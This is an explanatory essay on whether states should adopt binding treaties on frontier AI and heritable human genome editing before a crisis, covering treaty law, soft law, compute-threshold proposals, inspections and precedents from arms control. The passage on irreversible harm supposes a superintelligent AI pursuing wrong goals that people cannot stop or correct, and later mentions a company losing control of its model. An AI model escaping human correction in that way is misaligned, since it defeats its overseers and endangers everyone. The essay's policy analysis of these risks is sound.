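# Binding treaties on dual-use technologies before a crisis: what nuclear and climate agreements show for AI and human genome editing

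## What binding treaties, dual-use technology and early action mean

Governments, scientists and lawyers disagree about whether states should accept binding limits on a dangerous technology before it has caused a disaster. A treaty creates binding duties under international law for the states that accept it. Efforts to control nuclear technology came late. Harris, Acton and Lin, in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, date them from shortly after the first use of atomic weapons in 1945.

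The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence (AI) and human embryo editing. In the medical journal JAMA, the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson have called for scientific and ethical standards with credible international oversight. Ross wants enforceable rules before embryo editing moves from research towards clinical use, according to a local news report, *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026). On AI, more than 100 experts from governments, universities, national laboratories and companies met in California in April 2026 to discuss restraint in the nuclear and biological fields. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, three of the organisers, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), describe the meeting as a test of whether these groups could reason together before a crisis.

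### How states make and leave a treaty

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the general rules on treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever it is called.

Before a treaty can be negotiated, somebody has to put the subject on an international agenda. In *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, Wilson and Baum (2013) reviewed the bodies that might do this and found no easy candidate. Only member states and certain United Nations (UN) bodies can place an item before the General Assembly. The World Health Organization (WHO) has a public health mandate, which does not cover AI. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, works on the ethics of new technologies but usually promotes non-binding texts. Wilson and Baum leaned towards a new international body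 that would study the technologies first and draft a treaty later.

Delegates then negotiate a text and adopt it. Adoption requires the consent of all participating states or, at an international conference, a two-thirds vote unless the delegates choose another rule. It settles the wording but does not yet bind anyone.

Signature usually comes next. In most treaties with many parties, it is only a statement of intent. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Handbook*, a state that signs subject to ratification takes on no positive duties under the treaty. It must still refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but this duty ends if the state makes clear that it will not join.

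Ratification is the act by which a state consents to be bound. After signing, a government has time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs, generally with no deadline. To ratify, it must deposit a formal document with the treaty's depositary, often the UN Secretary-General; a vote in the national parliament is not enough. States that never signed can usually join later in a single step, called accession.

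A treaty enters into force, and becomes binding, when it meets the conditions in its own text, often a fixed number of ratifications. Some treaties also require ratification by particular states, so any one of those states can block entry into force. The Vienna Convention was adopted in May 1969 but didn't enter into force until January 1980. If a treaty on a fast-moving technology took that long, its technical assumptions would be more than ten years old when it took effect.

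Once a treaty is in force, the parties must carry it out in good faith and cannot use domestic law to justify breaking it. The treaty does not bind other states without their consent. This protects sovereignty but also permits free riding, in which an outsider benefits from other states' restraint without limiting its own conduct. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a party that rejects an amendment remains bound by the old text, so updating the rules can leave members with different duties.

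Some treaties end on a set date. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. Many others have a clause that lets states withdraw. If a treaty has no such clause, a state may leave only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

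In a treaty between two states, a material breach by one also entitles the other to terminate or suspend it. When a treaty has many parties and one commits a material breach, the rest can terminate it only by unanimous agreement, but any one of them may suspend its own performance if the breach radically changes everyone else's position, as cheating on a disarmament treaty might.

Fundamental change of circumstances is another ground for ending or leaving a treaty, but the United Nations convention defines it narrowly. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties they still have to perform. States that sign a treaty because they expect a technology to advance would find it hard to argue later that they didn't foresee the advance. If they want room to revise or leave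 the treaty, they would do better to write that into the text.

### Soft law, moratoria and framework conventions

States can also agree on rules without making a treaty. Soft law covers declarations, guidelines and codes that states or professions are expected, but not legally bound, to follow. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, whether a document is binding depends on whether the parties intended to create binding obligations, not on its title. Negotiators often choose the word "declaration" to signal that they are stating aspirations, as in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, but the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty. Soft law can also become binding through custom, as parts of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights may have.

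Political scientists often place agreements on a scale from soft to hard law instead of dividing them into binding and non-binding. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) defines fully hard law as a combination of precise rules, legal obligation and delegation to a third party, such as a court that can interpret the rules. Weakening any of these makes an arrangement softer. On this scale, a vague treaty with no court or inspectorate is fairly soft, even though lawyers would call it binding. This matters when comparing a treaty with a code of conduct, because a precise code may constrain behaviour more than a binding promise to cooperate.

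A moratorium halts an activity for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. It can be voluntary or legally binding. In 1974, leading molecular biologists asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and researchers largely complied without any treaty. States could also write a moratorium into a binding agreement, with an end date or conditions for lifting it.

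States can also use a two-step method that falls between a full treaty and a soft declaration. They first agree on a framework convention, in which they accept general duties and set up institutions such as regular meetings of the parties. Later they add protocols with specific limits. Taylor and Bettcher's *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* describes an advantage of this method, which is that states can add protocols as the science improves or political agreement develops. Environmental negotiators were the first to use it on a large scale, and health negotiators borrowed it. The American Society of International Law's *World Health Organization's Framework Convention for Tobacco Control* describes how the tobacco convention left advertising, product regulation, illicit trade and liability for later protocols.

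The method is appealing when a technology's risks are still unclear, because governments can agree to meet before they settle on a numerical limit. But a framework may limit very little by itself, and a state that joins it can still refuse a later protocol, which is a separate treaty.

### Two technologies and two senses of "dual-use"

In its narrow sense, which export law uses, "dual-use" means useful for both civilian and military purposes. The European Union requires a licence to export listed items, including software and technology, that have both kinds of use. The categories in EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls* include nuclear materials, computers, lasers and propulsion systems.

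In its wide sense, "dual-use" covers any technology with both beneficial and harmful uses. Biologists adopted this sense because the same laboratory skills can be used for medicine or bioterrorism. Harris and colleagues note that researchers at the University of Maryland use an even broader definition, which includes well-intentioned research that accidentally causes harm. The definition changes what a treaty must do, because export controls and inspections are designed to prevent hostile use and offer little protection against a sincere doctor's mistake.

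Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is dual-use in both senses. The same kind of model can help a company write software and a military staff interpret warnings of an attack. Shaw and colleagues add that AI might help nuclear-armed states design more sophisticated warheads, or make dangerous organisms easier to design. They cite the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that restraint is harder when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is deeply integrated into both the armed forces and the economy. In their view, AI has both features to a high degree.

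Many proposals to limit frontier AI rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and developers train it by running data through it and altering the parameters to reduce its errors. For standard language models, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token (a word or part of one). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Compute appeals to treaty drafters because it is a quantity, whereas what counts as "most capable" changes over time.

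Genome editing means making deliberate changes to DNA, and the law treats it very differently depending on which cells are changed. Somatic editing changes a patient's body cells, such as blood stem cells or eye cells, and the changes are not meant to be inherited. In 2025 doctors cured a baby of a potentially lethal genetic disorder with customised base-editing molecules, which alter individual letters of DNA, according to The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026). Heritable editing changes eggs, sperm or embryos used to start a pregnancy, so descendants may inherit the result. South Africa's research ethics council withdrew its guidance on heritable editing in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that a national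 consultation began in October 2026 and that its questions still include whether to allow heritable editing at all.

Heritable editing is dual-use mainly in the wide sense. It might prevent serious inherited disease, but it might also injure a child, pass an error to later generations or serve a market in preferred traits. A military use is hard to imagine, if only because an edited embryo takes about two decades to become an adult. Editing microbes to make weapons belongs under biological arms control. Rival states therefore have less reason to fear falling behind in heritable editing than in AI, though competition between clinics or for medical prestige remains possible.

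### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known statement of the timing problem comes from the British scholar David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Society could steer a technology early in its life but knows too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so, and by the time those effects are plain, control has become costly and slow. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* traces this formulation to page 19 of the book. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes a shorter version, which begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

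The dilemma begins with how little people know about a new technology's effects, many of which appear only when people use it at scale and adjust their lives to it. The technology later becomes harder to control because firms, workers and customers acquire an interest in keeping things as they are.

Some technologies have been regulated successfully, which would be impossible if the dilemma were literally true. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, points out that a new machine often causes harm in a familiar way. A new engine still emits known pollutants, so regulators can anticipate the damage without understanding every detail of its design. Civil nuclear power, which Collingridge treated as a leading example of his problem, became much safer than its critics expected, partly because a few competent operators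 could build in several layers of protection. The article finds control harder where the causal mechanism is new, where the danger depends on how people respond, or where the technology is diffuse and weakly defined. Frontier AI has much in common with those harder cases. Heritable editing is easier to define because it is a specific medical act, but its effects may take a generation to observe.

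Treaties add a second difficulty. *A theory of international technology regulation* (2025), which uses nuclear power and synthetic biology as its cases, argues that states struggle to cooperate early on because they are uncertain what a new technology will bring and unequal in their capacity to exploit it. Cooperation gets easier with time, but by then industries and existing rules are established. The paper therefore predicts that rules will become firmer over the years without changing much in substance. If that is right, the content of a weak early agreement matters more than its negotiators may think.

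Genus and Stirling stress Collingridge's less familiar advice to keep several technical options open and to prefer decisions that people can correct at tolerable cost. He did not conclude that governments should always act early. For treaties, his advice favours early rules with a workable way to change them. It does not support permanent bans or waiting as a general rule.

### What "before a crisis" can mean

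An anticipatory agreement limits a technology before the harm it addresses has occurred or before the technology is widely used. Shaw and colleagues define the military version, anticipatory arms control, as seeking restraint before a technology arrives in forms "already militarized or difficult to restrict". Their definition depends on the state of the technology rather than the number of deaths it has caused, and it does not require a treaty. They think AI is poorly suited to older arms control, in which states define, limit and monitor a capability, and they look to AI laboratories as well as governments for restraint.

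Other writers who call for action "before a crisis" may mean a different moment. They may mean before any harm, so an agreement reached after a single injured patient or serious accident would already be late. They may mean before large harm, when small accidents can provide useful evidence and a catastrophe is still avoidable. Or they may mean before wide deployment, while few people depend on the technology and few firms would lose from restricting it.

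These moments can fall years apart. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chemicals that damage the ozone layer, came before most of the skin cancers that scientists feared from ozone loss. But it came after the chemicals were widely deployed. Taylor and Bettcher put world consumption of chlorofluorocarbons, the main group of those chemicals, at 1.1 million tonnes in 1986.

Heritable editing is still early if measured by deployment, because it is not a routine treatment anywhere. It is less certain to be early in the strictest sense, because the first edited babies, whose births became public in 2018, could develop problems that take years to appear. AI as a whole is already in wide use, so a treaty can no longer precede its deployment. A treaty could still come before a particular capability is released, or before nuclear war planners adopt it, but the time left to act differs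 for each new capability.

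## The case for binding agreements before a crisis

The people who want treaties before a disaster have different fears. Some AI researchers fear human extinction, while many human-rights lawyers and bioethicists fear a market in designed children. Their arguments draw on the same five premises:

1. The first serious harm may be irreversible, or too large for anyone to learn from.
2. Restraint costs less before industries, armies and clinics depend on the technology.
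3. Voluntary promises fail when rivals compete.
4. States have accepted comparable limits before.
5. Treaties take years, so work that begins after a disaster comes too late.

The case for binding agreements before a crisis depends on all of these premises. Governments could wait for an early accident and then act if such accidents were small and instructive, and a treaty would add little if companies kept voluntary promises under pressure.

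### Why advocates would not wait for the first accident

The starkest claim of irreversible harm concerns artificial superintelligence, or AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that developers are not on track to make such a system safe. Engineers do not set a model's parameters by hand, and nobody can inspect them well enough to know how the model would act in unfamiliar situations. If a superintelligence pursued the wrong goals, people might be unable to stop it. Small accidents would not prepare them, because the hardest problems are likely to appear only at capability levels where nobody could recover from a failure.

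The probabilities behind this argument are expert opinions. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task, while the majority gave lower odds. Scher and colleagues argue that societies already take strict precautions against far less likely and far less deadly risks, for example in the nuclear industry.

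Heritable editing threatens fewer people, but an edit can pass to descendants who never agreed to it. Andorno, Baylis and colleagues (2020) warn in *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* of unanticipated biological effects in the edited children and their offspring. Doctors could learn from one child's injury, but the child would still have been harmed. The case for a treaty here therefore depends less on how many people a first accident would harm than on the wrong done to individuals and on how a market for heritable editing would affect society.

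The premise about cost fits heritable editing better than AI. *National and global bans on reproductive human cloning*, a campaign article, urges action before cloning and inheritable modification develop further "as techniques, as ideology, or as market goods". Andorno and colleagues cite as warnings the fertility clinics that promote sex selection for social reasons and the commercial stem cell clinics that sell risky, unproven treatments. No comparable industry yet depends on heritable editing.

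AI already has such an industry. Scher and colleagues accept that a halt would hurt companies and financial markets and give up the American lead, but they argue that waiting would do even more harm. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of capability about threefold a year, so with each year of delay, inspectors would have to find groups of chips about a third the size. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, a treaty would have to cover its use as well as the training of new ones.

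The argument about rivalry is that every developer might prefer that all of them stop, yet each fears stopping alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without global enforcement, they estimate that the next competitor would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. In 2013 Grant Wilson argued in *Minimizing Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks from Emerging Technologies through International Law* that states, too, may put speed before safeguards if they think a rival will. Scientists can also move abroad. The American physicist Richard Seed threatened to take his human cloning work to Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it.

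Voluntary restraint sometimes works. Molecular biologists largely kept to their own pause in 1974, and Scher and colleagues cite the guidelines that followed in 1975 as evidence that scientists may accept research bans voluntarily. But no large industry was racing to develop the same technology at the time. Rivals who break voluntary promises would also have little reason to keep a treaty unless it let them check on each other and penalised cheating. The premise about rivalry therefore supports a treaty with inspections and penalties, but not a vague one.

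Scher and colleagues draw their precedents mainly from arms control. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A later protocol banned the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people, but did not ban testing them. Scher and colleagues say that such cases show a plan is feasible, not that it will work. Nuclear weapons spread to India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The world has so far survived those four failures, but Scher and colleagues say a superintelligence treaty could not survive one.

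Heritable genome editing has closer precedents. Andorno and colleagues count more than 50 countries whose laws require restraint, including 29 that have ratified the Oviedo Convention, a binding European treaty on biomedicine. The convention dates from 1997, two decades before the first gene-edited babies were born.

Finally, treaties take a long time to negotiate. The START treaty of 1991, which cut American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, followed nine years of intermittent negotiation. Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign their draft soon, because the political will is missing. They want a text ready for when leaders decide to act, which is a stronger argument for drafting early than for signing early. They sketch a gradual route to an agreement, starting with a joint American and Chinese declaration, followed by confidential yearly disclosures about powerful systems and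 then negotiated limits.

Wilson and Baum add that many governments suffer from treaty fatigue. Some developing countries lack the staff to administer more agreements, and some rich ones dislike international law or its cost. Wilson and Baum's list of things that might overcome this fatigue includes relentless campaigning, an imminent threat and a global catastrophe. If only a catastrophe would overcome it, advocates can at most finish a draft treaty beforehand.

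### What the AI proposals would ban, and when

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article in the Michigan Journal of International Law, argues that existing AI rules cover matters such as consumer safety, cybersecurity and privacy, but not threats to human existence. There are several proposals to fill that gap.

The draft by Scher and colleagues, which has fifteen articles, is the most detailed. It forbids every party to develop or deploy superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can predict which training run would produce such a system, the draft presumes that any unauthorised run above its limits is an attempt to build one.

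The agreement is meant for as many states as possible, but the United States and China would run it. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so each would have a veto. Together they could also amend the treaty for everyone else. A technical body would handle daily business. In an emergency, its head could change the limits immediately, for up to thirty days without the council's approval.

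| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Ban |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, with more than 10²³ operations | Ban |
| Training above 10²² operations but below those bans | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | No oversight |
| Keeping a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

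These limits are low. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the amount that would trigger the ban. The technical body could still allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars or safety testing, and people could keep using existing models.

The limit on chips follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s, which are widely used AI chips, cost about $500,000 in 2025. At a realistic but optimistic speed, they would need 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations, the level that requires approval, and two years to perform 10²⁴, the level that is banned. An owner just inside the chip limit could therefore hardly reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues describe their figures as best guesses that need further study.

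States would have 120 days after entry into force to find their larger clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register, which they would update at least every 90 days. A party that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection. Once the council agreed, the host would have 24 hours to open the site, and no country would face more than 20 challenge inspections a year. Under the consensus rule, however, the United States or China could block an inspection on its own soil. The draft also lets their rivals use other sources of information, including their own intelligence services and whistleblowers, to whom parties would offer asylum.

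A limit on computation would not work for long by itself. If training efficiency tripled every year, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without oversight. The draft therefore also restricts the design of more efficient AI chips and research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

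Enforcement would start with trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any party with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage it through cyber operations, seize its chips or attack its hardware militarily. This would also apply to states outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but lawyers disagree about how far that right covers pre-emptive attacks, and treaty members cannot waive the rights of a state that never joined.

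The draft is in effect a binding moratorium, because its restrictions would last until conditions for lifting them are met, which might take decades. Possible conditions include a multi-year record of solving the problem of aligning AI with human goals.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a "conditional" treaty that lets development continue by default. Developers who exceed a compute threshold would have to submit to audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable.

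Much then depends on the tests. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a prompt can significantly change a model's results, and that Britain's institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also describe a disagreement about the burden of proof. The researcher Luca Righetti wants tests that would clearly persuade policymakers of danger, such as a controlled trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence of safety. When the evidence is unclear, development continues under Righetti's approach and stops under theirs.

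Advocates of compute limits also disagree widely about where to set them. In the international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the threshold at which regulation begins varies from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some proposals add a higher threshold, above which only a single international laboratory could build models.

The seven principles that followed the Asilomar meeting of April 2026 set no number at all. Shaw and colleagues list them as follows:

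- AI must protect human survival.
- Humans must keep meaningful control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- AI governance must strengthen non-proliferation and strategic stability.
- AI developers must help to anticipate risks.
- Monitoring and verification that use AI must be responsible and ethical.
- Governance must include the whole world.
- AI must not enable disinformation or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities.

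The conference secretariat released these principles, which do not bind any state. Shaw and colleagues say they did not rely on existing treaty meetings because the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document, after its negotiators had deleted every reference to AI from the draft. The organisers plan a second Asilomar conference for April 2027.

The three approaches would therefore apply at different moments. Scher and colleagues would stop large training runs before anyone had shown a model to be dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues would stop development when an audit gave a reason to. The Asilomar principles don't restrict training and focus on nuclear and biological uses. Someone who fully accepts the argument from irreversible harm will think an audit of a finished model comes too late, because the dangerous system would already exist. Someone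 less sure of the argument may prefer Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty, which gives up fewer benefits if the fears prove wrong.

### The human-rights case against heritable editing

*Protecting the Endangered Human* (Annas, Andrews and Isasi, 2002) called for a treaty against human cloning and inheritable genetic alterations sixteen years before the world learned of the first gene-edited babies. The proposed convention would outlaw attempts to start a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or intentionally modified genetic material. This rule is much clearer than a compute threshold for AI. It would not restrict the treatment of existing patients, and a laboratory would break it only by trying to start a pregnancy.

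They argue mainly that human rights rest on common membership of one species, so a technique that could divide the species would endanger those rights. Wilson reports that they also think only a body representing the whole world should decide whether to use such a technique. The species argument has some force against ambitious enhancement but is weak against the most likely medical use, which would replace a disease-causing stretch of DNA with the version most people already carry.

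The Geneva Statement relies more on equality. It grew out of a meeting near Geneva in January 2019, and its 21 signatories include scientists, ethicists and campaigners. Andorno and colleagues begin by disputing the medical need for heritable editing, which would create a future person with altered genes rather than cure an existing one. Parents at risk of passing on a disease can already adopt or use donated eggs or sperm. In nearly every case they can also have a healthy, genetically related child by screening embryos before pregnancy, a step that editing would still require.

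They argue that a rule allowing only medical uses would not hold, because the boundary between therapy and enhancement is hard to define and harder to police, especially if the profession regulates itself. Wealthy parents could buy supposed upgrades under pressure to give their children an advantage. Even if the upgrades did not work, the belief that some people are biologically better can feed discrimination. The Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, adds that spending on the technique would draw attention away from the social causes of unequal health.

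These are predictions, and the evidence for them comes mostly from the history of eugenics and from other fertility markets. The phrase "nearly every case" also implies that a few couples have no other way to have a healthy child who is genetically theirs, and a total ban would deny them this one. Andorno and colleagues ask for broad societal consensus before any decision to proceed, and they note that a group of scientists and ethicists reaffirmed this condition when it called for a global moratorium. States could write the condition into a treaty, but they would first have to decide how to recognise a consensus.

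### One treaty for several technologies

Wilson wanted a single treaty for bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI because he thought all three could cause a global catastrophe. In 2013 he saw an immediate danger only in bioengineering. Two years earlier, scientists had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread easily among ferrets.

He gave three main reasons for combining them. The technologies are likely to merge, for example in an AI system that designs organisms. The public would have one place to debate which risks to accept. And states could add a newly discovered danger without negotiating a new treaty. A standing body of experts would write the detailed rules, which might include permits, laboratory standards, limits on publication or outright bans. States could overrule the experts by a majority or a two-thirds vote.

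One objection is that such a treaty would be too general, since AI and genome editing need different rules, such as a limit on training operations for AI and a ban on starting certain pregnancies for genome editing. Wilson's design partly addresses this by leaving the specific rules to the experts. But governments would then be signing before they knew what they would have to give up, and few are likely to give an outside body the power to ban a whole industry.

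Nuclear practice also supports using several treaties. Scher and colleagues note that separate agreements created the international inspectorate, limited the spread of nuclear weapons and reduced the superpowers' arsenals. They expect different agreements to cover different parts of their plan too. Wilson's idea looks more workable as a framework convention, with a shared expert body and a separate protocol for each technology.

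### Would the argument justify banning almost anything?

If an irreversible harm justified a ban however unlikely it was, nearly any new technology could be banned, because somebody can imagine it causing a catastrophe. Before the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, began operating, critics went to court to stop it because they feared a global disaster. Wilson recounts that the laboratory's own scientists found no significant risk, while some outside experts disagreed. The collider has run without causing any such harm, but a rule that banned technologies over every remote fear would have prevented it from operating.

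The probability of a catastrophe has to count as well as its size. A 10% chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to an expected 800 million deaths, while a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight. Only the first could justify very burdensome limits. The argument becomes unreasonable only when people treat the loss as infinite, as some do when they count every future generation, because even a minute probability then justifies any limit, however burdensome.

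Wilson proposes two rules to limit precaution. Restrictions would begin only when the available evidence gave "reasonable grounds for concern" that a risk exceeded the acceptable level, and developers could then try to rebut that evidence. If nobody could estimate the probability, states would have to guard against the worst case only if the cost was modest and did not displace other crucial spending.

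A halt on frontier AI that might last for decades would be a substantial sacrifice. Scher and colleagues agree that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technologies, but they defend this one by treating superintelligence as an exception. Their case therefore depends on the estimate of roughly 10% being close to correct. If the true figure were thousands of times lower, the same reasoning would support audits and research but not a ban.

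A related objection is that precaution should apply to the ban as well, because people may die of diseases that a more advanced AI would have helped to cure, and those deaths are irreversible too. The reply is that governments can lift a mistaken halt, but nobody can reverse human extinction. This reply holds for humanity as a whole, but not for patients who die before the halt is lifted.

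## The case against binding agreements now

Most critics of an early treaty accept that AI or heritable editing could do serious harm, but they doubt that binding limits are the way to prevent it. Some want soft law first, because its drafters can revise it as the science changes. Others would build institutions and write draft texts now, but expect states to sign only after a shock. The strongest opponents think binding limits would do harm, by helping a dishonest rival or by keeping a treatment from families with a genetic disease.

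### Soft law first

In *Germline genome editing*, Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021) argue for starting with soft law on heritable editing. They consider a moratorium, national legislation and a treaty, and conclude that none would achieve its aims alone.

Before starting a moratorium, states would have to agree on exactly what it would ban and justify to each other the date or condition that ends it. If only some countries joined, researchers could move to the places with the weakest oversight. Scientists in related fields might also abandon useful work because of the paperwork or because the public would confuse it with the banned research.

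National laws have other weaknesses. Kaan and colleagues cite a survey of 18 countries that found they generally banned clinical use, but some bans had exceptions and other rules were too vague to follow. Legislators also answer to religious voters and national industries, and a law on such a divisive subject is hard to amend once passed. An early statute could therefore lock in a view that scientists and ethicists were still working out.

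States negotiating a treaty would have the same disagreements, and the talks could last so long that the text would be obsolete when it took effect. In many countries, a treaty also has no force in domestic courts until the legislature passes a law to implement it. Kaan and colleagues cite the UN's declaration on human cloning as a warning. Many of the countries that rejected it had scientists whose research it would have affected, while religious views decided the position of others. However, that declaration was not binding, so soft law does not remove disagreements between states either.

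Kaan and colleagues propose an "informed adaptive consensus" instead. Researchers, doctors, ethicists, patient groups and companies would agree on what is acceptable given present knowledge, and revise that agreement as the evidence changed. Organisations that control money, publication and access to patients would then enforce it. A journal could refuse to publish a paper, a foundation to fund a project, and a fertility clinic to offer the procedure. Once expert opinion had matured, governments would write the consensus into law.

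Voluntary standards have precedents in medicine. Hundreds of journals voluntarily follow the ethical rules of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors. Good Clinical Practice, an international guideline on clinical trials, began as a consensus document, and most technologically advanced countries have since put a version of it into their regulations.

The ability to revise rules matters because editing tools keep changing. *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* (Bao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of base editing. The older tool, CRISPR-Cas9, cuts both strands of the DNA, so safety reviewers look for large deletions and other damage at the cut. Base editors don't rely on that kind of cut, but they can alter neighbouring letters by mistake. Reviewers following a rule written for CRISPR-Cas9 might therefore look for the wrong errors.

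Soft law is weakest against people who don't care about their professional standing. *The Ethics of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology* points out that Chinese guidelines already prohibited research on heritable editing for reproduction when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui created the first gene-edited babies. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* describes a survey of 39 countries in which 25 had legislated bans, while China, India, Ireland and Japan relied on guidelines, which are harder to enforce. A journal's refusal would not deter a clinic that is paid directly by wealthy parents and doesn't want to publish. The National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), an international commission's report, warns that professional self-regulation may be insufficient and asks countries without legal penalties to consider them. A treaty alone would not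 have stopped He either, since China would still have had to enforce it.

Critics can also ask who belongs to the consensus. The Geneva Statement demands a "broad societal consensus", which Kaan and colleagues reject because, they argue, inequality shuts much of the world out of any supposedly global debate. They would instead give most influence to people who work in the field, and they urge those people to speak up publicly for its benefits. People in that position may not be the best judges of when to restrain the field.

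Peczeli (2024) argues that governments can adapt existing arms control methods to AI and other emerging military technologies. Besides treaties, these methods include political commitments, norms of behaviour, export controls and measures to build confidence between armed forces. States could start with these non-treaty methods while they still disagree about a treaty, though Peczeli does not rule out binding agreements.

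### How old law copes with new technology

New rules of any kind are less urgent if old ones already apply. To test how well old rules apply, Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, recruited 450 advanced law students and practising lawyers from 62 countries through five American law schools for a writing contest with about $25,000 in prizes. Each participant advised a client on a fictional treaty.

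The scenario was set in 2039, under a treaty that limited each country to 1,000 "restricted" satellites. Participants had to decide whether a new satellite counted towards the limit. Canfil randomly varied the satellite, the wording of the treaty and the client. The satellite was either a small advance on older ones or had a kind of orbit that the drafters had apparently never considered. The treaty's definition was either specific or more general. The client was either a neutral registry or the government of the country that had invented the satellite and wanted to use it.

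With the specific definition, participants readily restricted the ordinary satellite but tended not to restrict the novel one, an effect of nearly five points on a seven-point scale. With the general definition, they tended to restrict both. Advisers to the interested government reached much the same conclusions as advisers to the registry but gave different reasons, warning more often that an implausible reading would damage the government's credibility.

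Canfil distinguishes general rules from vague ones. A ban on vehicles in a park is general because it covers a broad category whose members are easy to recognise. A narrower ban on horse-drawn carriages, if passed in 1885, would not have covered the car, which was invented a year later. A vague rule depends on words like "high" or "low", which each side can interpret as it likes.

Two treaties on chemical weapons illustrate the difference. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 has fewer than 350 words and condemns using poisonous gases and "all analogous liquids, materials or devices" in war. After American and South Vietnamese forces used powerful new tear gases in Vietnam, most other governments held that the ban covered tear gas. American officials wanted to join the protocol but found almost no support for a reading that excluded it, and President Ford eventually largely renounced the use of tear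 gas in war.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is about 200 pages long and lists chemicals by their structure. The lists omitted novichok, a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had secretly developed. Updated lists did not take effect until more than two years after a novichok attack in Britain in 2018. But the convention also bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not it is listed, so Canfil goes too far in treating the omission as a loophole that kept other members from finding Russia in breach. The lists matter mainly for declarations and inspections. The general ban is itself an example of the broad wording that Canfil recommends.

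*The LLM Mirage* (2026) applies a similar idea to military AI. The law of armed conflict already requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful, and the paper recommends judging AI systems the same way, by their intended use and foreseeable effects. It argues that limits on training compute overregulate harmless models and may miss systems that someone has turned into weapons. But the law of armed conflict would do little about a civilian company that lost control of its model in peacetime.

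Canfil's results count against narrowly worded treaties more than against early ones, since a treaty in general terms might last for decades. But inspectors need something to measure. Scher and colleagues' draft tries to meet both needs by combining a general ban on superintelligence with numerical limits that a technical body can change.

### Prepare now, sign after a shock

Some advocates of a treaty think governments will not sign one until something frightens them. According to the political scientist John Kingdon, policy changes in short windows when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Advocates should not want a disaster, but they can have a proposal ready in case one happens. Scher and colleagues see their own draft this way.

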